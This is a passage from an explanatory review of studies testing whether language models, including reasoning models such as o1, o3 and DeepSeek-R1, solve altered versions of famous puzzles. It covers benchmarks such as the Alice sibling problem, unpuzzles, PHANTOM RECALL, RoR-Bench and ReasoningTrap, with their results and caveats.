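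cpldcpu compares the models' mistakes to the *Einstellung effect*, a psychologists' term for people's tendency to apply a familiar routine where it doesn't fit. The November 2024 notes also record which models avoided them. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, were the only ones to solve the trolley prompt with five dead people. Here are some of the others:

| Prompt | Correct response | Results noted by November 2024 |
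|---|---|---|
| The host opens the contestant's own door, and the contestant picks again | Switching makes no difference | GPT-4o and Yi-Large solved it, GPT-4 Turbo failed |
| A barber shaves all the men who visit him. Does he shave himself? | He can, without any paradox | No model was consistently right; Yi-Large and a tuned Gemini Pro each succeeded once |
| A dead cat goes into Schrödinger's box. How likely is it to be alive? | Zero | No model was consistently right without extra hints |
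| A farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage needs to get the goat across | Take the goat over | All tested models gave the long solution |
| Which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of steel? | The feathers | Large models seemed to manage, many smaller ones failed |

These observations are informal and don't include the number of attempts or a rule for what counts as solving a prompt, so they can't be turned into accuracy figures. Some prompts also lack a clear answer, and cpldcpu concedes that one about a surprise execution is open to interpretation. By November 2024 cpldcpu had begun a more formal evaluation on a subset of the prompts. The notes do suggest that larger models did better on the feathers prompt, and that even GPT-4o, which did comparatively well, failed some trivialized versions.

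### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In one question, Williams and Huckle asked how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer is one, but GPT-4 Turbo answered two. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) focuses on a similar problem, in which the model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister.

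The study is relevant here because it tests whether a model follows a problem's logic when superficial details change, and because the researchers later added o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The problem about Alice's siblings is not an altered version of a famous puzzle, so a wrong answer is not a memorized-answer error. The researchers wrote four versions with different numbers and sibling order, and tested each model on each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

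The paper's journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), reports average accuracies of 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Every other ordinary model in that comparison scored below 40%. An earlier version reported 65% for GPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3 Opus, but its averages included results from a prompt that told models to answer without any working.

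Simpler questions about the same family served as controls. Most models, including ones that scored zero on the main question, could say how many siblings Alice had, how many brothers her sister had and how many girls there were in total. Their failures on the main question were therefore not due to arithmetic or family vocabulary. On the versions that models usually failed, their most common wrong answer was the number of Alice's sisters, which leaves out Alice. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised average accuracy, but performance still varied greatly with the numbers in the puzzle.

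On the Alice problem, accuracy rose with model size in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 1.5 to 72 billion, with the smallest models near zero. On the memo trap, accuracy had fallen with size in most families. A plausible reason for the difference is that the Alice problem has no famous answer that larger models would have memorized more thoroughly, so greater size only helps.

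Publishing the Alice problem may have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on it. Anthropic released the model in June 2024, shortly after the problem appeared online, and it answered three of the four versions correctly every time. It did much worse on a closely related problem about Alice and Bob that the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original problem had entered the model's training data. To test whether this could produce such a gap, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on examples of the Alice problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions but remained poor on the Alice-and-Bob problem. The prompts in *Misguided Attention* are also public, so training on them could likewise raise a model's score without improving how it handles new altered prompts.

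### One reasoning model succeeds and its sibling fails

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues tested both on the Alice problem and on harder versions of it. In one, the model has to work out how many cousins Alice has from a description of aunts, uncles, nephews and nieces on both sides of the family. This takes a few additions and subtractions, and the model must not count Alice and her siblings among their own cousins.

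GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20% on the cousin problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got close to 40%. o1-preview was right nearly every time, whatever numbers the problem used. But o1-mini scored close to zero, no better than the ordinary models, even though OpenAI had reported that it beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. Reasoning training was evidently not enough on its own. Size is the obvious candidate for explaining the gap, although OpenAI has not disclosed how else the two models differ.

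To challenge o1-preview, the researchers wrote a problem about two circles of colleagues with one woman in both. o1-preview's accuracy varied from below 60% to above 80% when a single number in the problem changed. The later o3-mini's accuracy ranged from below 10% to above 90% on the same problem.

An average can hide such swings, so Nezhurina and colleagues devised a robustness score that penalizes them:

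1. Measure the accuracies p₁ to p_K on K versions of a problem, and take their average.
2. Divide each accuracy by the sum of all K, which gives shares x₁ to x_K.
3. Compute the evenness of the shares, H = −(1/log K) Σ xᵢ log xᵢ. It is 1 when all the accuracies are equal and 0 when a single version accounts for every correct answer.
4. Multiply H by the average accuracy.

Two models that both average 25% across four versions of a problem can get different robustness scores. A model that always solves one version and never the others scores 0, while one that solves each version a quarter of the time scores 0.25. o1-preview scored 0.9 across four kinds of problem, excluding the original Alice question. All the other models in that comparison, including o1-mini, scored below 0.5.

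DeepSeek-R1 also outperformed ordinary models, but less reliably than o1-preview. The researchers tested the models on the cousin problem, the colleague problem and one about Alice's male and female friends. The largest ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3, averaged well below 20%, while R1 and most of the larger open reasoning models scored roughly between 30% and 60%. On the friends problem, R1's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 20% when only the numbers changed.

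Some of the open models had learned to reason by imitation. Their developers took an ordinary model and trained it on written chains of thought, often ones that R1 had produced, without any reinforcement learning. Nezhurina and colleagues compared scores on the friends problem with scores on the 2024 mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used to track R1-Zero's progress:

| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics | Friends problem |
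|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 32 billion | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | undisclosed | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama | 8 billion | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 0.3% |

s1.1 learned from only about a thousand of R1's examples and still beat R1 on the friends problem, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for the gain. The two distilled Llama models suggest that size continues to matter after reasoning training. The last row is an oddity that the researchers don't explain: a model that solved most of the competition problems got an elementary question about friends wrong almost every time.

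### Rare tasks and improbable answers

In a 2023 paper, McCoy and colleagues argued that training a model on next-word prediction, or *autoregression*, leaves "embers" in its behavior even on tasks that seem unrelated to it, such as decoding a cipher. They predicted that a model would do worse when the task is rare in its training text, and also when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. After OpenAI released o1-preview, they ran it on a selection of their earlier tests and compared its results with those they already had for five other models.

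They tested the effect of task rarity with five pairs of common and rare variants. One pair was the acronym tasks, and another was sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. o1-preview did about equally well on both variants in all five pairs, which none of the older models managed. This was its clearest improvement, and it is encouraging for altered puzzles, which also require a model to do something slightly different from what it has usually seen.

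But o1-preview's scores were so high that the test might have been too easy to show a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. One was sorting a list of words, which now all began with *i*, so the model had to compare later letters. o1-preview was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. The other task was decoding a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, by 13 places in the common variant and 12 in the rare one. o1-preview decoded both about equally well when the messages were highly probable, but did better on the common variant when they were less probable.

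o1-preview also used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare variants of the acronym and cipher tasks than on the common ones, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. This extra work can go unnoticed when the score is near perfect. In the other three pairs, token use hardly differed between variants.

Improbable answers had a clearer effect. On all four tasks that tested this, o1-preview did better and tended to use fewer tokens when the correct output was probable text. Besides the cipher, the tasks were decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping certain words with the ones before them. o1-preview often beat the older models, most clearly at swapping words, but it showed the same trend they did.

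McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model still writes its chain of thought by choosing probable words, so the old bias may operate at every step. Or, if the model in effect chooses among several lines of reasoning, it may favor one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. Either would be a problem for altered puzzles, whose correct answers are often less familiar than the memorized ones. The size of the problem can't be estimated from this study, because its tasks have no famous wrong answer that the model could give instead of the right one.

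### Crediting the chain of thought

In the introduction to *Misguided Attention*, cpldcpu wrote that models had steadily improved on the prompts, especially since o1, whose internal chain of thought lets it correct earlier mistakes. The introduction gives no o1 score to support this, and the November notes on individual prompts mention only models without reasoning training. The Alice problems offer some support, since o1-preview scored near 100% on the cousin problem and GPT-4o scored below 20%, but o1-mini failed even though it also wrote a chain of thought.

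Outsiders could not check whether o1 had begun with the memorized solution and then abandoned it, because OpenAI showed users the final answer and the number of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues told ordinary models to think carefully and double-check, and in other experiments asked them to revise wrong answers, but the models mostly failed to find their mistakes. So if o1 did correct itself, it had probably learned to do so in training.

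General ability is another possible explanation. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024) reports a significant improvement on 105 high-school and college problems that Davis and Aaronson had assembled the year before, although the model still often struggled with spatial reasoning. Those problems weren't built around famous puzzles. A model that improves on them might also do better on altered versions of famous puzzles because it is better at solving problems in general, even if its tendency to repeat memorized answers hasn't weakened.

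o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning training. OpenAI did not disclose either model's size, training text or other training, and any of these could have contributed to the gap. o1-preview was also newer, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that it may have seen their problems, or similar ones, in training. None of these studies tested o1 on both famous puzzles and their altered versions, so they couldn't measure how often it still gave the original answer to an altered puzzle, or whether its gains came with more mistakes on the originals.

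## 2025: reasoning models and ordinary models compared on altered puzzles

In 2025 three research groups each tested reasoning models and ordinary models on a collection of altered puzzles, along with the originals. The reasoning models did better on two of the collections, sometimes by a wide margin. On the third, a set of Chinese school-level problems, almost every model did badly and reasoning models had only a small advantage.

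### A puzzle about chameleons

Malek and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 97 well-known puzzles and wrote a trivialized version of each, called an *unpuzzle*. In one of the originals, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color.

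They can't. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to become maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The same goes for the other colors, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

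The trivialized version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The two texts differ by only two characters, the changed digit and an extra question mark.

o1 correctly answered yes, but it never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons. Instead it adapted the proof for the original. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones, and showed that no meeting changes the remainder when this sum is divided by 3. The sum starts at 45, which leaves no remainder. If all 47 chameleons were purple the remainder would be 2, if yellow 1, and if maroon 0. o1 concluded that they could all turn maroon. Its calculation rules out purple and yellow but doesn't prove that maroon is possible.

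Gemini 1.5 Pro also worked with remainders and answered no, the answer to the original puzzle. It calculated the remainder of 47 divided by 3 as 1 instead of 2. With the right remainder, its test would not have ruled out maroon.

### Results on all 97 puzzles

The researchers collected one solution from each model for every puzzle and every trivialized version. One of four people graded each answer, and all four discussed the ambiguous ones. They also looked for *context corruption*, their term for assumptions or steps wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. In the most extreme cases, which they called *delirium*, the model gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original's.

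In the table, accuracies are percentages and gaps are in percentage points. The last two columns count solutions to the 97 trivialized puzzles, and the corruption count includes the delirium cases.

| Model | Type | Originals | Trivialized | Gap | Context corruption | Delirium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | ordinary | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 | 80 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 | 76 | 31 |
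| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ordinary | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 56 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 59 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | ordinary | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 | 41 | 14 |
| o1 | reasoning | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 | 38 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 | not counted | not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 | 34 | 20 |
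| o3 | reasoning | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 | not counted | not counted |

The gaps here come from subtracting the published scores. The paper's text instead gives gaps of 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

All four reasoning models beat all six ordinary ones on the trivialized puzzles, with o1 scoring 40 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning models also did better on the originals, so nothing suggests that they improved by treating every classic puzzle as a trick question. But even o3 solved 13 fewer trivialized puzzles than originals.

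The counts of carried-over material show that reasoning models recited less often, but they don't show that the remaining errors were of a different kind. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 22 gave a solution that was almost entirely the original puzzle's, as did 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. The proportion was lower for GPT-4o (31 of 78) and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking (14 of 50). Malek and colleagues left out o3 and R1 because they often gave only a final answer, but noted that the two models' wrong answers usually matched the original.

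o1's response to the Linda problem is a clear case of delirium. In the original, psychologists describe a politically active woman called Linda and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second option, although it can't be more probable than the first. The trivialized version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. o1 explained the famous fallacy and chose bank teller.

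Some models noticed a change and then explained it away. One trivialized riddle has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 answered three, the solution to the original, and suggested that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks. In another puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that four people and their supplies weighed 290 kilograms, acknowledged that their boat could carry 300, and still planned five crossings.

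A model's wrong answer to an altered puzzle doesn't always come from the original version. One puzzle asks how many socks a man must take from a drawer in the dark to be sure of a black pair. In the trivialized version, he only needs one sock for each foot, so any two will do. o1 answered four, the solution to another well-known puzzle, about getting two socks of the same color.

The scores overstate how often models fail on altered puzzles in general, because Malek and colleagues told the puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer or solution, and to try another edit if they didn't. This check also disadvantages whichever models the writers used for it. The instructions don't list these models, though one example mentions an answer from Gemini.

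### The same logic with a different story

To measure how much the famous wording contributed to the errors, the researchers reworded 64 trivialized puzzles and called the new versions *context-shifted*. In the football version of the chameleon puzzle, 31 Spurs fans and 31 Arsenal fans can pair off and join the 49 Chelsea fans.

The last column below shows each model's reworded score minus its trivialized score, which measures the penalty for resembling a famous puzzle. The penalty is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages of the 64 puzzles.

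| Model | Type | Originals | Trivialized | Reworded | Penalty for resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| o1 | reasoning | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ordinary | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | ordinary | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
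| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o3 | reasoning | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

R1 and o3 have the smallest penalties, but the ranges for reasoning and ordinary models overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had a slightly smaller penalty than o1. Two ordinary models also scored higher than o1 on the trivialized puzzles, which conflicts with the ranking on all 97 puzzles.

One reason may be that the two sets of results come from different graded answers. GPT-4o's 33% on 64 puzzles is 21 correct answers, but it had only 19 correct in the hand-graded set of 97, which should include those 64. GPT-4o may have been run again, or its answers graded differently, so it is safer to compare scores within each table than between them.

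With only 64 puzzles, many of these differences could be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for 64 questions is about 6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the measured difference.

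The rule is only approximate here because the penalty compares one model on two versions of each puzzle. GPT-4o's penalty of 19 points is well outside the range of chance, but the penalties for o1, R1 and o3 are each too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o's penalty is 14 points larger than o3's, but that difference combines the uncertainty of both penalties. Its margin of error is about 16 points if the errors are independent, so even this contrast is inconclusive.

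These intervals may also be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often on smaller tests.

All nine models did better on the reworded puzzles, but the way the researchers chose the puzzles would produce some gap by itself. They looked for trivialized versions that large models failed, but kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. They used o1 and a Gemini Flash model to write the reworded versions, so those two models' scores on them may be especially inflated. The results show that resemblance to a famous text causes some of the errors, but not precisely how much reasoning training reduces the effect.

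### A reasoning model that did worse

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are the most closely related pair in the study. Flash Thinking, the reasoning model, solved 36% of the trivialized puzzles, while the ordinary model solved 53%. Malek and colleagues wrote that thinking models did better on the trivialized puzzles and listed Flash Thinking as one of those models, but it did worse in the only puzzle scores they published for it.

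A stronger tendency to give the famous solutions doesn't explain this result well. Flash Thinking also did worse on the reworded puzzles, by 22 points, and its penalty for resemblance was smaller than Flash's (12 points against 17). The two models were about equal on the originals. Flash Thinking was worse, too, at counting several words at once in a passage, a task with no famous original. Google had released it as an experimental model, and it may have been less reliable on easy questions. Its scores show that a model with reasoning training can do worse than a closely related model on altered puzzles, but they don't show that the training made memorized-answer errors more common.

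### Phantom Recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles by hand. Some change a number or a condition, and many make the puzzle trivial. In one jug puzzle, a prisoner needs exactly 4 liters of water to escape, and one of the jugs already contains 4 liters. The researchers reported that the leading models solved the original puzzles with near-perfect accuracy.

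Three people graded the answers that six commercial models gave to the altered versions. The researchers arranged the models in pairs, one "thinking" and one "non-thinking" from each company:

| Thinking model | Non-thinking model | Accuracy | Solved by both | Only by thinking model | Only by non-thinking model | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4o | 59.7% and 29.5% | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 |
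| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% and 48.3% | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.4% and 46.3% | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 |

The puzzles that only one of the two models solved are the most informative. If the models were equally good, each should solve about half of these, and a split as uneven as OpenAI's 48 to 3 would be practically impossible by chance. A split at least as uneven as Google's 33 to 18 would happen about one time in 20, and one at least as uneven as Anthropic's 37 to 25 about one time in six. The true uncertainty is larger because the 149 versions come from only 25 puzzles. The OpenAI difference is therefore solid, the Google difference is borderline, and the Anthropic difference could be luck.

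o3 solved nearly everything that GPT-4o did, but the other thinking models each failed a substantial number of puzzles that their partner solved. All three thinking models still failed more than 40% of the altered versions, even though they could solve the originals.

Some official answers are debatable. In one puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The official answer is that they can't collide, since they all go the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude gave the original puzzle's answer of 3/4, which assumes that each ant chooses its own direction. The altered sentence is so odd that a person might also suspect a mistake.

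In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of armed guards, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual riddle, the lions haven't eaten for years, so they are dead. All three models wrongly said that lions would be dead or harmless after three days. But the official answer, the first room, depends on reading the ungrammatical phrase as meaning that the fire is safely inside a fireplace.

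The researchers also tested five open models, first with an ordinary request to reason step by step and then with a much stricter prompt. The stricter prompt told the models to read the problem twice, check their answer, and avoid relying on memorized solutions or assuming a standard interpretation. It also allowed them to reply that information was missing.

| Open model | Original prompt | Strict prompt | Gain in points |
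|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7% | 56.4% | 6.7 |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% | 6.1 |
| Llama | 30.9% | 35.6% | 4.7 |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% | 10.1 |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% | 5.4 |

The gains are modest but consistent. The researchers added rules to the prompt as they found new kinds of error, so it might help less on other puzzles. The scores cover only the altered versions, so they can't show whether the warnings made models worse at the originals.

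Qwen's score is surprisingly high for a model that the paper identifies as having 7 billion parameters. It beat GPT-4o by 20 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 3. Its wrong answers averaged 51 reasoning steps, compared with 5 to 9 for the other open models. An automatic grader may have scored the open models while people graded the commercial ones, but this is unlikely to explain a 20-point lead, because the researchers found that their automatic grader agreed with people about 96% of the time.

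### What else changed between the models

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues credited o3's lead over GPT-4o to its chain of thought. But the two are different models, not one model with thinking on and off, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The OpenAI and Anthropic pairs each match a newer model with an older one. Claude Sonnet 4 can run with or without extended thinking, so comparing its two modes would have been a cleaner test for at least one company. The study also asked the ordinary models to reason step by step, so it does not compare written reasoning with no reasoning.

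Ordinary models were improving too. On the 97 trivialized puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scored 27.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 scored 48.5%, both without thinking. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 38.1%. These gains of about 21 points are about half the 40-point difference between GPT-4o and o1, so that difference shouldn't all be credited to reasoning training. Reasoning training may also have contributed to the Claude gain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been trained to reason at length, although the researchers turned this off.

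Newer models may also have seen more altered puzzles in their training text, since the *Misguided Attention* prompts and similar examples had been public for months. This exposure could teach a model to detect changes in famous puzzles without reasoning training.

The models may also differ in size, and the companies have not disclosed enough to rule that out. Jang and colleagues reduced these difficulties by comparing more closely matched models on *ReasoningTrap*, their own set of altered problems. One of the three studies discussed here also includes such comparisons, and in those the reasoning models' advantage almost disappears.

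### Small differences on Chinese school problems

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese. Seventeen people gathered original problems, mostly from brain-teaser collections and children's puzzles, that leading models could solve. They then changed as few words as possible so that each problem needed a completely different solution. Changing only the numbers didn't count. Other people checked each pair for errors and ambiguity.

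In one pair, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours with a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 144 kilometers at 18 km/h, then returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat *drifts* downstream for 8 hours. It covers only 24 kilometers at the current's speed of 3 km/h, so the return trip takes 2 hours. o1 answered 12 hours to both. It made the same mistake when the researchers replaced "drifting" with "floating", but detected the change when they used both words.

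Each model answered every text problem five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched the official ones. These are the average scores for some of the models, in percent:

| Model | Type | Originals | Altered versions | Altered versions, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | reasoning | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | ordinary | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | ordinary | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
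| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on | reasoning | 81.9 | 23.8 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking off | ordinary | 73.7 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 71.9 | 18.7 | 27.3 |

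o1 had the highest score on the altered text problems, but it was only 9 points ahead of GPT-4o, compared with 40 on the trivialized puzzles. Thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 2 points and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2, both too little to count as an effect. It helped more on the originals, where Gemini gained 8 points. R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, by almost 15 points on the originals but only 4 on the altered versions.

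Larger models also scored higher, mostly on the originals. Qwen 2.5's score on the originals rose from 35% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 14 billion, while its score on the altered versions rose only from 13% to 19%. Across all the models, those that scored higher on the originals generally did better on the altered versions too (a correlation of about 0.72), but the improvement was small compared with the errors that remained.

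It isn't clear why reasoning models have so much less of an advantage here than on the trivialized puzzles. Models rarely recognized that 32 of the altered text problems have no solution, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because o1 still scores only about 34% and GPT-4o about 25% without those problems. The changes in RoR-Bench may also be easier to overlook. A single verb turns the boat problem into a different one, while many of the trivialized English puzzles contain an obvious absurdity. The altered problems also aren't necessarily trivial, because the writers were asked for a different solution method, not an obvious answer.

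The pattern was different for the image problems, many of which show famous optical illusions with a question altered so that the usual explanation no longer applies. o1 scored 90% on the originals and 19% on the altered versions, and GPT-4o scored 87% and 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the originals but got about 34% of the altered versions right, with or without thinking. Yan and colleagues found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to name the famous illusion in their answers. Recognizing the illusion helped them with the original question and may have distracted them from the altered one.

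### Warnings and problems without a solution

A model might treat an alteration as a typo and answer the question the user seemed to mean. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a warning that the problem was correct as written and should be taken literally. The last column of the table gives the results. o1 gained 11 points and GPT-4.5 almost as many, so models had probably treated some alterations as typos. But even with the warning, no model got more than 41% of the altered text problems right.

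The warning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the altered puzzles by 9 points with thinking off and 4 with thinking on, but had little effect on R1's. It lowered scores on the original puzzles by an average of 3 points, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's fell from 82% to 44%. When asked whether a coin game was fair, for example, Gemini responded that the problem did not define fairness. o1's score on the originals did not change, so such a warning can help a model without leading it to find faults in ordinary questions that have none.

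The researchers also tried giving models the original problem and its solution as an example before the altered version. Together with the warning, this raised o1 to 49%, its best result, and R1 to only 29%. In one puzzle, four people have to cross a river with one swimming ring, and in the altered version three of them can swim. Two can swim across while the other two use the ring, so the whole group can cross in 10 minutes. o1's prompt included the original, where someone must keep bringing the ring back, and its answer to the altered version still sent the ring back.

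The problems without a solution caused the most trouble. o1 recognized 14% of them and R1 only 3%. The researchers then combined the warning with an example of another unsolvable problem:

| Model | Type | No help | Warning and one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | ordinary | 13.1% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 5.6% | 46.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| o1 | reasoning | 13.8% | 41.3% |
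| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 3.1% | 11.3% |

With only 32 problems, the smaller differences mean little, but R1's is too large to dismiss. GPT-4o started at a similar level and solved four times as many after the same hint. Reasoning training may have contributed to R1's small improvement, since the mathematics questions DeepSeek used for it had known solutions. Training on such questions might teach a model to keep looking for an answer even when there isn't one. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and o1's much larger improvement suggests that any effect depends on how a company trains its model.

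## 2025: the same models with and without reasoning training

Jang and colleagues, from the South Korean university KAIST and the company AITRICS, compared reasoning models with closely related ordinary models on altered problems. In four of the seven comparisons, they tested a single model with its thinking mode on and off. On altered puzzles, three of those four models did much worse with thinking on, and the fourth model's performance was unchanged.

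### Infertile rabbits and a half-empty garage

Their test, ReasoningTrap, has two parts. *ConditionedMath* contains 84 competition mathematics problems with an added or changed condition. Of these, 34 come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 50 from the standard MATH500 set. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini propose five unusual modifications of a problem at a time, and kept those that were valid, solvable and different from the original in more than their numbers. One original problem is to find the probability that a runner wins exactly five of six races, when each result affects the odds of the next. The modified version has only one race and includes the condition that he wins it.

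The other part, *PuzzleTrivial*, contains 80 altered puzzles built from ten puzzle ideas. One idea is the Fibonacci puzzle with the "permanently infertile" rabbits. In the original, each pair produces a new pair every month once it is old enough, so the number of pairs each month runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on.

Another puzzle alters Hilbert's hotel, a thought experiment about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms. The hotel can still take a new guest if everyone moves up one room. In the altered version, a parking garage with infinitely many spaces is only partly full, so a new car can take an empty space.

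Every model received the same request to reason step by step, so the ordinary models also wrote out their working. A program checked the mathematics answers for an exact match, and a language model graded the puzzle answers, which were often full sentences.

### Noticing the condition and using it

A model can fail on the rabbits in two ways. It may never take in that they are infertile, or it may take this in and then calculate the usual growth anyway. Besides pass@1, Jang and colleagues used three measures to separate these failures:

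- The *perception score* is the share of runs that show an understanding of the changed condition. GPT-4o mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether any of it resembled a step in the official solution to the altered version.
- *Accuracy given perception*, which the researchers call p-pass@1, is the share of correct answers among the runs that passed the perception check.
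- The *contamination ratio* measures how much of the reasoning follows the original problem. A program splits the response into *n* paragraphs and compares each with the solutions to both versions. If *k* paragraphs are more similar to the original's solution, the ratio is *k/n*.

Suppose a response about the rabbits has 20 paragraphs. Five take the infertility into account, and 15 resemble the Fibonacci calculation. The response counts as having perceived the condition if one of the five comes early enough, but its contamination ratio is 15/20, or 75%.

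Accuracy changed little up to a contamination ratio of about 40%, then fell sharply. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, contamination grew as the reasoning went on. A model can evidently consider the familiar solution for a while and still abandon it. A ratio above 40% doesn't necessarily stop it from doing so, because the ratio has no neutral category, and even a paragraph of routine algebra counts toward one solution or the other. Difficult problems might also produce both more familiar-looking steps and more wrong answers.

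### Results on the altered puzzles

All figures in this table are percentages. In each pair, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second is for the reasoning model.

| Model pair | pass@1 | Perception score | Accuracy given perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 67.7 and 37.2 | 84.2 and 96.3 | 74.3 and 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 64.5 and 38.0 | 86.2 and 97.4 | 74.2 and 38.5 |
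| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 73.3 and 52.8 | 89.3 and 79.7 | 80.0 and 65.9 |
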